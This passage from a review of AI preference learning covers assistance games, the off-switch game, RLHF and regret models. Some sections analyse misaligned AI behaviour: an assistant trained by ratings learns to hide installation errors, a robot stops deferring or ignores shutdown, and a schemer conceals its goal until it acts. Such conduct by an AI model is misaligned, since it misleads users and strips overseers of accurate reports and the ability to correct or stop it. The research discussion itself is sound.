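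### The hot mess theory

In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess theory of intelligence, which holds that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent. People, for example, are clever but often undermine their own plans. To test the idea, he asked volunteers to list 60 organisms, people, organisations and machine-learning models. One group then ranked the list by intelligence, and another ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single, consistent set of goals explained each entity's behaviour. Among living creatures, organisations and machines alike, those ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

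This was a small pilot study. Five people ranked intelligence and six ranked coherence, and those six disagreed widely. Sohl-Dickstein also points out that sensible actions can look incoherent to people who don't understand them. If that happened here, the survey would be evidence that intelligent agents are harder to read, whether or not they have consistent goals.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a group that includes Sohl-Dickstein, replaced these opinions with measurements. They gave a model the same problem at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

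error = bias² + variance

*Error-incoherence* is the share of a model's error that comes from variance (random differences between its answers) rather than bias (making the same mistake every time). Hägele and colleagues found that it rose with the length of a model's reasoning on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They found the same pattern when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which suggests that the rise isn't only due to harder questions needing more reasoning.

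In one family of models, larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed about the same or rose, though that trend was noisy. Averaging many attempts at a question reduced the variance, but an agent acting in the world usually can't take the same step many times and average the results.

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it can rise as a model improves. Suppose a model passes each test in a set with the same probability p. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence is p. A model that improves from 60% to 95% therefore goes from an error-incoherence of 0.6 to 0.95, even though it fails far less often. This does not explain the result for reasoning length, because accuracy was about the same for longer and shorter attempts at the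 same question.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the paper's abstract emphasises the exceptions, although larger models were more coherent in most of the settings, and that the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle which conclusion to draw.

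The results of Hägele and colleagues don't contradict those of Mazeika and colleagues or Wang and colleagues, because a model can rank outcomes consistently and still fail at a hard problem in a different way each time. Hägele and colleagues measured errors on tasks with a known target, so their results provide little evidence about a model's preferences when it succeeds. In a reply to critics, Sohl-Dickstein argues that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently produce an outcome that people didn't want. That is true once the schemer acts on its goal, but until then it could answer every question correctly, and there would be no error to measure.

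### From a ranking to a final goal

Even a preference ranking that predicted a model's behaviour in every situation would mix what the model wants for its own sake with what it wants as a means to something else. Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence of this mixture. In toy examples where one state could lead to another, larger models placed more value on states that were likely to lead to good ones. A model's high utility for widely shared subgoals, such as getting money or avoiding shutdown, therefore reveals little about its final goal.

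The aversion to tedium is ambiguous in the same way. All three tedious tasks had answers that someone could check, and none of the creative tasks did. A list of 80 temperatures offers twice as many chances for a mistake as a list of 40, so a model trying to avoid mistakes would also prefer the shorter list. An experiment could separate the two explanations with tedious tasks that have no wrong answers, such as writing down random digits. Similarly, a model that avoids unwelcome truths may be trying to spare the user's feelings or to avoid a bad rating.

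It may also be unclear whose preferences an experiment measures. Language models can adopt personas, or characters, with very different preferences. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* identifies a pattern of activity inside two models that tracks which tasks they prefer as the prompt changes. According to a summary from MATS, an AI research training programme, the same pattern predicts the choices of an evil persona whose preferences are the opposite of the usual assistant's. Looking inside a model can therefore help to predict its choices, but the pattern isn't a fixed set of goals, since it can represent opposite preferences in different personas.

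Models can often tell a test from real use, so their behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of what they would do elsewhere. Slama and colleagues also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, to measure automatic responses. They did not look for hidden aims or deliberate concealment, and a model that needs to reason to hide its goals would have had little chance to do so in their experiments.

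## Learning from a person who is trying to be understood

Unlike a system that hides its goals, people who want a machine's help often go out of their way to make their wishes clear. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning ignores this, because it treats the person as an expert who acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that making a cup of coffee efficiently is an inefficient way to teach a robot to do it. A good teacher would also show the robot where the spare coffee is and what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hot plate.

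They also point out that a robot shouldn't adopt the reward function it infers as its own, because a robot that inferred a person's desire for coffee would then want coffee itself. In their model, the robot's goal is always for the person to do well, and it uses what it learns about the person to achieve that.

### A game with one shared reward

The model is a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H and a_R are their actions. Only the human knows θ, the numbers that describe what the human wants. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human. Because they share a reward, both do better when the robot knows more about θ, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though no rule requires it. Researchers now usually call games like this *assistance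 games*.

In one example, the human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees this choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignores the robot will make two staples. A robot that expects such an expert then concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, and makes 90 staples. But if the human made one of each, the robot would conclude that θ is exactly 0.5, the only value at which an expert would do that, and would make 50 of each.

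| The human makes | Value | The robot makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| one of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

By making one of each, the human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. The same calculation favours one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). If the robot knows that the human reasons this way, it will take one of each as a signal that θ is in this range and that the human cares about both. Its best response is still to make 50 of each. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so the two strategies form an equilibrium.

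Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this game to prove that expert demonstration is not always the best way to teach a robot, even when the robot expects it. The benefit of signalling is small in this game. Only 11% of the possible values of θ fall in the range, and averaged over all possible values, signalling adds about 0.3 to a total of 69.

In their experiment, a simulated human steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then had to navigate on its own from a random square. The expert version of the human went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The teaching version gave up some reward to show the robot other good areas too. Across 500 random reward functions, teaching led to significantly lower regret, whether the rewards depended on three features or ten.

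Regret was lowest when the robot assumed the human was fairly careful but not perfect. A robot that expects perfection predicts the same path for many different rewards, so the human can't show it which one is right. The simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot would learn, which real teachers rarely do.

Solving these games exactly takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced that computation by an exponential factor and removed the need to assume that the human is rational. In the larger problems that could now be solved, the human still taught and the robot interpreted the human's actions as teaching.

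### When the machine expects a teacher

The equilibrium works only if each player is right about the other. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens when the robot is wrong about the human. A *literal* human just does the task, while a *pedagogic* human chooses actions to inform the robot. A literal robot assumes the human is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the human is pedagogic.

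In their example, the robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and must work out whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal human walks on it half the time, but a pedagogic human always does, to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the grass is forbidden, then sees the human keep to the pavement. A literal robot raises that chance to two-thirds, while a pedagogic robot becomes certain. The literal robot is not sure enough if the human was teaching, and the pedagogic robot is too sure, and possibly wrong, if the human was just walking.

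To see what these errors cost, suppose the robot later has a chance to cross the grass, which is worth 3 if the grass is allowed and −1 if it isn't. The literal robot always crosses, because even a one-third chance that it is allowed is good enough. The pedagogic robot crosses only if the human did. On average, they get:

| | Literal human | Pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1 | 1 |
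| Pedagogic robot | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Milli and Dragan prove that a pedagogic robot with a literal human never does better than a literal robot with a pedagogic human, in any game where the players share a reward. The proof compares both pairs with a literal robot and a literal human. The pedagogic robot with the literal human does no better than this literal pair, because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal human. The literal robot with the pedagogic human does at least as well as the literal pair, because the pedagogic human chooses actions to suit the literal robot.

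They conclude that a literal robot may be safer when we don't know how people will behave. But the theorem doesn't settle which robot to build, because that also depends on what share of people teach. In the grass example, the pedagogic robot does better on average if more than a third of people teach.

The evidence from real people favours the literal robot more strongly. Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles. Each of the three colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, and the robot had to use a person's route to infer which colours were safe. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others knew that a learner would see their route and that they would also earn the learner's points.

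The literal robot was more accurate with both groups, although its lead with the people who were trying to teach could have been due to chance. With simulated teachers, the pedagogic robot had been much more accurate. One reason for the difference is that only 70% of the real teachers fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. But when Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell only to 90%, still higher than the literal robot's. The real teachers must therefore have departed from the model in other ways too.

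A model that predicts people better wouldn't necessarily solve this. Milli and Dragan construct a case where the more accurate model of behaviour is worse for inferring the reward, because the observer underestimates how common one of the two rewards is and the less accurate model happens to make up for that error.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) defend robots that expect people to teach them. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. An L shape needs one block on top and one at the side, while another shape needs both at the side. Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the person wants the L. If the person puts a block at the side, a literal robot still thinks the L is twice as likely as the other shape, because someone who wants an L might also start there, so it puts the last block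 on top. If the person puts a block on top, the robot adds one at the side. The robot completes an L either way, so someone who wants the other shape can't get it.

A pedagogic robot reasons that someone who wanted the L would have started on top to avoid confusion, so it takes a block at the side as a request for the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough to achieve the best possible result in games where every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. They argue that these robots give people more control, even if the robots model them inaccurately.

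That is true for people who know how the robot will interpret them. But if someone wants an L and casually starts at the side, the pedagogic robot will complete the wrong shape. If 80% of people want the L and nobody is trying to teach, the literal robot completes the right shape 80% of the time and the pedagogic robot only 60%.

### Why an uncertain machine asks first

A robot can also learn by asking. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that has a plan but isn't sure whether the human will like it. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off. Let U be the plan's value to the human, with 0 for being switched off. The benefit of asking is then

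Δ = E[U · P(human allows the plan | U)] − max(E[U], 0)

For example, suppose the plan is worth either 10 or −10:

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Acts at once | Asks a human who never errs | Asks a human who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If the human never errs, the robot does at least as well by asking first as by acting at once, and it does strictly better whenever it is unsure whether its plan is good or bad. The human's decision to switch it off gives it useful information, and unlike most agents, it prefers to be shut down if its plan is bad.

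The benefit shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and a confident robot that expects human errors will act without asking. Sometimes it should, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) extend this to a long series of orders, each of which the robot can obey or disobey. They measure *obedience*, the probability that the robot follows an order, and the *autonomy advantage*, the average extra reward it gains by choosing for itself instead of always obeying. The advantage can be positive only if the robot sometimes disobeys. They prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human never makes a mistake. In their simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed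 only the orders that were best for the human.

We would want this from a robot with a correct model. But if the model leaves out something the human cares about, sensible orders can look like mistakes to the robot. The simulated robots with missing features disobeyed too often, and some did worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be, but eventually gained the full advantage. It therefore seems safer to include too many features than too few, much as Freedman and colleagues recommended erring towards giving a robot too many options.

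Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks whether some reward could explain each order on its own. If a robot that picks the best-fitting reward has the right features, it should nearly always find such an explanation. If it often can't, it should suspect its model and keep obeying. In simulations with ten trial orders, this test helped robots with missing features and did not harm the others.

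### Fully updated deference

A robot that defers to people only because it is uncertain about its goal will stop deferring once it has learned everything its model allows. *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that this defeats the purpose of the off switch. The robot lets people correct it because they know something about its goal that it doesn't, but it could do even better by learning this from them and then pursuing the goal itself. If it can foresee this, it may also resist being switched off before then, so that it can finish learning and act.

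This is harmless if the robot ends up with the right goal, but a robot with a wrong model can become confident in the wrong goal. The observer of the doughnut buyer, for example, reached odds of 22,000 to 1 that doughnuts were better than the café by 2. Suppose a machine with these beliefs is ordering lunch. It expects to gain 2 by ordering doughnuts at once, but only 1.76 by asking first, because it estimates a 12% chance that the person would mistakenly refuse, so it orders without asking. If the person objects anyway, the odds drop only to about 3,000 to 1.

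Making sure that a robot can never learn its goal from people's behaviour won't keep it deferring to them, because it will then have no reason to think that they would pursue the goal better than it would. Uncertainty that no observation can reduce doesn't help either, because the robot will do whatever is best on average across the goals it still considers possible.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows how a simple programming error could make a robot ignore an instruction to shut down. The robot chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the −50 look like 54. A robot with this error prefers the risky plan whatever the human says, so it ignores the shutdown instruction. The human therefore has a 5% chance of losing 50, an average loss of 2.5, and can never gain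 more than 2. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the instruction, the human can again expect to gain from using the robot. But this fails if the robot can avoid situations where the instruction works.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records a short debate between Russell, who helped develop assistance games, and Yudkowsky, who considers the objection decisive. Russell replied that a robot could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given the true goal zero probability. He added that if the robot's final goal were only slightly wrong, and people got 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still be much better off than without the robot.

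Yudkowsky answered that the robot doesn't have to be certain to stop deferring. It will stop when it no longer expects to learn anything worth the effort of finding out. He thinks any learning rule we now know how to write down would by then have led it far from what people value. According to the write-up of the debate, the main disagreement is whether a robot could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

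The doughnut example suggests that it could, and that Russell's condition isn't enough. The observer at first considered the true and false preferences equally likely, but its model of human error was wrong. Designers therefore need to include both the right reward and the right decision rule among the possibilities. Even then, the robot may not be able to tell which rule is right by watching people.

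### Helping people build houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers studied assistance games only in tiny worlds with a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied them to Minecraft, a block-building video game. The assistant helps a person build a house without knowing what it should look like. The grid has room for 1,100 blocks of ten types (counting air), which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. The pair gains a point for each correct change to a block and loses a point for each incorrect one.

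A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and the assistant uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions, as the program AlphaZero does in chess and Go.

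To train the assistant, the researchers needed a simulated person. Programs that built houses as efficiently as possible were much faster than real players and predicted their actions badly. Programs that imitated recordings of five people predicted actions well but built too slowly, because their small errors accumulated. The best assistants came from training with a combination of imitation and planning. With this simulated player, the results were:

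| Assistant | Player's building actions | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| none | 245 | – |
| predicts what the player will do and does it | 240 | 2.3% |
| also trained to imitate a human assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people then built the same house alone and with three different assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove other blocks that were wrong for the same reason.

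This shows that a machine can infer a complicated goal from a person's actions and be useful before it knows the whole goal. But the researchers told the participants which house to build, so the participants knew exactly what their goal was. The researchers knew it too, so they could train the simulated player on recordings of people pursuing that goal, whereas nobody has such recordings for what a person wants from a career or a friendship.

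Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge afterwards whether the assistant had completed it. This would encourage the assistant to ask clarifying questions and discourage it from deceiving the user, because the judge would be given the real task. A coding assistant could try to pass tests that the user can't see. The approach would still depend on how well the simulated users and their tasks represent real ones.

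### The obstacles that remain

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who play many rounds and must learn to communicate. The human's preferences can differ from round to round. The paper's algorithms run efficiently and, over time, earn at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption about the limits of computation is false.

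Even this guarantee requires the human to follow a particular algorithm and the assistant to see the reward after every round, when it would normally have to infer it. The sequence of preferences also can't depend on what the assistant does, which excludes people like Bob, whose preferences changed because of what the system showed him. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn when preferences depend on earlier rounds.

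Cooperation removes one source of ambiguity. An expert acts in the same way for many different rewards, but someone who wants to be understood can choose an action that distinguishes between those rewards, or answer a question. The machine still needs to know how people make mistakes, and now also how they teach. The games also assume that the human knows θ, but the doughnut buyer would teach a machine to order different things when setting out and at the door of the shop.

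*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) proposes an assistant that relies less on inferring preferences. It completes the obvious parts of a person's text and stops where the person has a real decision to make. This avoids guessing what they would choose, but limits the help to steps that would be useful whatever they want.

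## Learning from comparisons and written instructions

People can also tell a machine what they want by comparing two of its answers or by stating it in words. Chatbot developers rely on both methods. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A program called a reward model learns to predict these choices by scoring each answer, and the developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

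Researchers usually train the reward model on the assumption that people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, which is also used to rank language models' choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) note in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this is also known as the Boltzmann-rational model. It is the Boltzmann rule for two options with β set to 1, so if people pick answer A over answer B 73% of the time, A's score must be 1 higher than B's. RLHF is therefore revealed-preference inference with the Boltzmann rule as its behavioural model. Some methods train the chatbot directly on people's choices, without a reward model, but Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that these methods rely on the same assumptions about how people choose.

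Unlike shoppers, raters don't have to live with what they choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would shape an AI system. Some overrode their own judgement to teach it norms they thought it should have. Their choices then reveal what they want the system to learn, which may differ from what they would like to read.

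### Corrections, switches and words as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply the same formula to much of what people do around a robot. The robot needs to know which options the person had, and which robot behaviour each option stands for. If the person chose option c, which stands for the behaviour ψ(c), then

P(c | r) ∝ exp(β r(ψ(c)))

| What the robot observes | What the person could have done | What each option stands for |
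|---|---|---|
| a comparison | picked either of two routes | that route |
| a demonstration | shown any possible route | that route |
| a push | pushed the robot in any direction | the robot's route, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| the off switch | switched the robot off or left it alone | stopping there, or finishing the route |
| an instruction | said something else | all the routes that fit the words |
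| praise or punishment | given the other one | the robot's route for praise, the route the person expected for punishment |
| the state of a room | left it in any other state | the past behaviour that leads to that state |

When someone switches off a robot, it can infer that the person thought standing still was better than the rest of its route, and avoid similar routes in future. If a robot finds a spotless carpet beside a worn path, it can infer that people have been taking care not to walk on the carpet.

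What an instruction implies depends on what else the person could have said. "Don't go into the water" fits both standing still and walking round the pond, so a robot that takes the words literally considers them equally likely. Suppose the only other instruction it expects is "Stand still", β is 5, and the person values the right behaviour at 1 and the wrong one at 0. Someone who wants the robot to stand still would mention the water only 8% of the time, because "Stand still" is clearer, compared with 92% for someone who wants it to go round. If the robot is told not to go into the water, the odds are therefore 12 to 1 that it should go round.

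The same formula applies to every kind of evidence, so a robot can combine different kinds by multiplying their probabilities. It can also work out which kind to ask for. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations were the most informative at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. The kind of feedback a person chooses is also evidence. Someone who switches a robot off could have corrected its route instead, which suggests that the route was not worth correcting.

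In a comparison, it is easy to identify the options the person considered, because the researchers supply both. For most other behaviour the robot has to guess them and can guess wrong, as Freedman and colleagues' robot did about the shopper who had not noticed the cheaper peanuts. But comparisons go wrong in other ways.

### Pooling people who disagree

A reward model normally learns from many people's choices, with no record of who made each one. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's data. This includes who the raters are, what they know and which instructions they received.

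Suppose 51 people prefer answer A by 1 and 49 people prefer answer B by 10. On average, B is better by 4.39. The reward model's verdict depends on how randomly people choose:

| How people choose | Share of comparisons A wins | Score the model learns | Answer the chatbot gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| always pick their favourite | 51% | A higher by 0.04 | A |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 1 | 37% | B higher by 0.52 | B |

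If nobody makes mistakes, A wins because 51 people prefer it, however strongly the other 49 prefer B. Under the Boltzmann rule, the 51 often pick B by mistake because they only slightly prefer A, while the 49 almost never pick A. B then correctly ranks above A, though the learned gap is still much too small. If the majority instead preferred A by 5 and the minority preferred B by 50, both groups would choose almost without error, and A would wrongly win again.

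With more than two answers, the reward model doesn't simply follow the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters compare random pairs, the learned scores rank answers by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average. Suppose the 51 people rank the answers A, B, C, the other 49 rank them B, C, A, and everyone answers without error. The second column gives the result if everyone is honest. In the third, the 51 people pretend to prefer C to B:

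| Answer | Average wins, everyone honest | Average wins, majority pretends |
|---|---|---|
| A | 51% | 51% |
| B | 74.5% | 49% |
| C | 24.5% | 50% |

When everyone answers honestly, B wins because everyone prefers it to C, even though most people prefer A. Without C in the data, A would have won, so the result depends partly on which answers the developers happened to include. The majority can also make A win by lying, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may have an incentive to do so.

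Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which slightly helps the majority and badly harms the students who need the grant. No method can always avoid this, because the researchers prove that if people choose without error, even unlimited comparisons don't always contain enough information to rank answers by their average value. The ranking is correct if the hidden differences affect all answers in the same random way, but a grant that matters only to some users doesn't meet that condition.

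Their remedy, *distributional preference learning*, estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign to developers that people may be judging by different standards. They tested the method on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters compared pairs of answers, judging half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. For prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. A model that learned ranges and judged each answer by the bottom of its range did so 13% of the time. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

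This helps guard against harmful answers, but judging answers by the bottom of the range means deciding whose objections count. The method also can't recover how strongly people feel if their choices don't show it.

When researchers know what the hidden factor is, they can model it directly. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) does this for simulated people whose choices follow prospect theory, a psychological account of how people respond to risk. A learner that modelled this response chose better actions on their behalf than one that assumed they maximised expected utility. When the simulated people did maximise expected utility, the simpler learner did better.

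### Rating what people can see

People can only rate what they know about, and a chatbot that uses software tools does much of its work out of sight. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant installing software for a user who sees only a log. The assistant can run the installation normally, run it with error messages hidden, or skip it.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 6 to the user, a failure with a visible error −5, a hidden failure −7 and no attempt 0. Any success appears in the log. If the log contains nothing about the installation, the user thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant never tried, and so rates such a log at −0.7.

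| What the assistant does | Real average value | Average value according to the user |
|---|---|---|
| installs normally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| installs with errors hidden | −0.5 | 2.65 |
| skips the installation | 0 | −0.7 |

Training on the user's ratings teaches the assistant to hide errors, the worst of the three options. To prevent this, the user would have to suspect a hidden failure at least 71% of the time when the log is empty. This happens even if the assistant starts with no wish to deceive, because the training rewards whatever looks best to the user.

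Too much suspicion also causes problems. If the user assumes that an empty log means the assistant did nothing, the assistant may learn to produce long, detailed logs that the user doesn't want. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving how much work they did and leaves no time to discuss next steps. They prove that, when what happened fully determines what people see, a policy that looks best but isn't must differ from the truly best policy in at least one of two ways: people overestimate it more, or it gives up real value so that people underestimate it less.

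The natural remedy is to include the user's limited view in the behavioural model. In four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF failed, this led to the best behaviour in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same to the user whether or not the assistant had been set to hide errors. The ratings therefore reflected only an average of what the two outcomes were worth to the user, so a reward that strongly favoured hiding errors still fitted the ratings.

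Developers would also need to know what each rater believes about what they can't see. If the ratings leave no ambiguity about the reward, small errors about these beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward. To rely less on modelling beliefs, Lang and colleagues suggest paying for some ratings by people who see everything, or letting raters question the AI system about what it did. Questioning the system requires a way to get truthful answers from it, which was an unsolved problem when they wrote.

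### What people judge when they compare

Even raters who see everything may not judge behaviour by the standard researchers assume. Researchers usually treat a rater's choice between two short stretches of behaviour as evidence of which has the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that people instead judge regret, which is how far each stretch falls short of the best that was possible.

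Suppose a delivery van is ten steps from its destination and each step has a reward of −1. Two steps towards the destination and two steps away both add up to −2, so a rater who judged summed reward would be indifferent. But the van that drove away now needs twelve more steps, so its two steps have a regret of 4, while the two steps towards the destination have a regret of 0. Most people would surely prefer the van that is getting closer.

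To test this, the researchers taught people a driving game with known payoffs in dollars and asked them to compare pairs of short drives. The data contained 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The regret model predicted these choices better, typically assigning a probability of about 57% to the option a person picked, compared with 54% for the summed-reward model and 50% for guessing. Neither model predicted individual choices well, but using the regret model to infer the reward also led to better driving.

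The two models also differ in which rewards they can distinguish. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, −1 becomes +1, and the van should now drive around forever. But the change adds the same amount to any two stretches of equal length, so comparisons based on summed reward can't distinguish a driver who wants to arrive from one who wants to keep driving, while comparisons based on regret can. The paper proves that unlimited regret-based comparisons always identify the best policies.

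Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, ask why RLHF works so well if its usual assumption is wrong. When people judge regret, the model learns a score of 0 for the best action in each state and a negative score for any other. If these scores are exact, an agent trained with them as rewards will still behave perfectly. If they contain errors, the agent may repeat a loop with a small positive total instead of finishing the task. The scores are also specific to the environment they were learned in, because they rate each action by where it led there.

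Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the difference between the two models mostly disappears for a chatbot that gives a single answer. The difference matters more for long tasks. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by imagining how it will continue. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) calls both models mainstream.

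Regret also has a weakness, because it assumes raters know the best possible behaviour and expect the machine to achieve it. *SP3O* (2026) proposes an intermediate model that requires raters to know less. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole runs instead of short stretches, but this makes it harder to tell which steps deserve credit.

Dandekar and colleagues model raters as judging options by what they believe the machine can manage, rather than by the best possible behaviour. Suppose a car can take a fast road along a cliff edge or a slow one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but a rater who prefers it may teach an imperfect car to drive off the cliff. In their experiment, simple interventions that changed people's beliefs about the machine's ability also changed their preferences. A comparison therefore depends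 on the rater's beliefs, as Tony's choice of pizzeria depended on his.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the model as it is and try to change how people answer, without changing what they want. Participants' answers closely followed either summed reward or regret when they could see the relevant numbers, and also after training. But researchers can show these numbers only when they already know the reward. In a follow-up, people who had to apply their training to a new task no longer conformed to one of the models, perhaps because of fatigue. Changing the wording of the question had smaller and less consistent effects.

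### Choices against written instructions

Written instructions could avoid some of these problems, since people can state reasons and exceptions that their choices don't show. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether people communicate better with an AI system through words or choices.

The study's 267 participants, all adults in the United States, first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, and could look back at their own choices as they wrote. Finally, they chose from 13 new pairs. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict these final choices from either the first choices or the instructions. Its predictions could determine a participant's bonus, so people had a reason to write clearly.

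| What Claude received | Later choices predicted |
|---|---|
| nothing about the person | 65% |
| the person's written instructions | 71% |
| instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| the person's 13 choices | 74% |

Choices did better than the participants' own instructions by a statistically clear but small margin, less than half a question out of 13 per person. Two choices could match the instructions if they came from the harder questions or from those designed to reveal departures from standard decision theory. Two choices from easy questions were not enough, because nearly everyone answers those questions the same way. Claude's own instructions did about as well as the choices, so text can convey the information, but people had trouble putting it into words. A standard economic model fitted to each person's 13 choices also did about as well, at 75%.

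Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. The advantage of choices was larger for people whose choices departed from expected utility theory. For example, someone may prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. Under the theory, dividing both probabilities by four shouldn't change the ranking. Each such pattern in a person's early choices lowered accuracy by about 4 points for instructions and less than 3 for choices.

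Participants also decided whether an agent should receive their choices or their instructions. Excluding ties, 56% picked the one that worked better for them, which is not significantly better than chance. Most picked the one they believed would do better, but they were often wrong. The main results were similar when Ellis and Huang replaced Claude with GPT-5.4.

This is good evidence about how to predict people's choices between lotteries, but much weaker evidence about their values, because the test treats the later choices as correct by definition. If someone writes "always take the higher average payout" and then picks a lower one, the test scores the instructions as wrong on that choice, even if the person would call the choice a slip. The doughnut buyer might likewise write "order me lunch at the café" and then buy doughnuts, and this kind of test would count the instruction as the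 error. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when stated and revealed preferences diverge, for instance because of impatience, it may be unclear which are the person's true preferences.

Lotteries are also an easy case for learning from choices, because most of what matters is how someone feels about risk, and a few questions about money can reveal that. A short list of choices would not show what a person wants from a friendship, and many things people care about never come up as a choice.

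### Inferring values from other values

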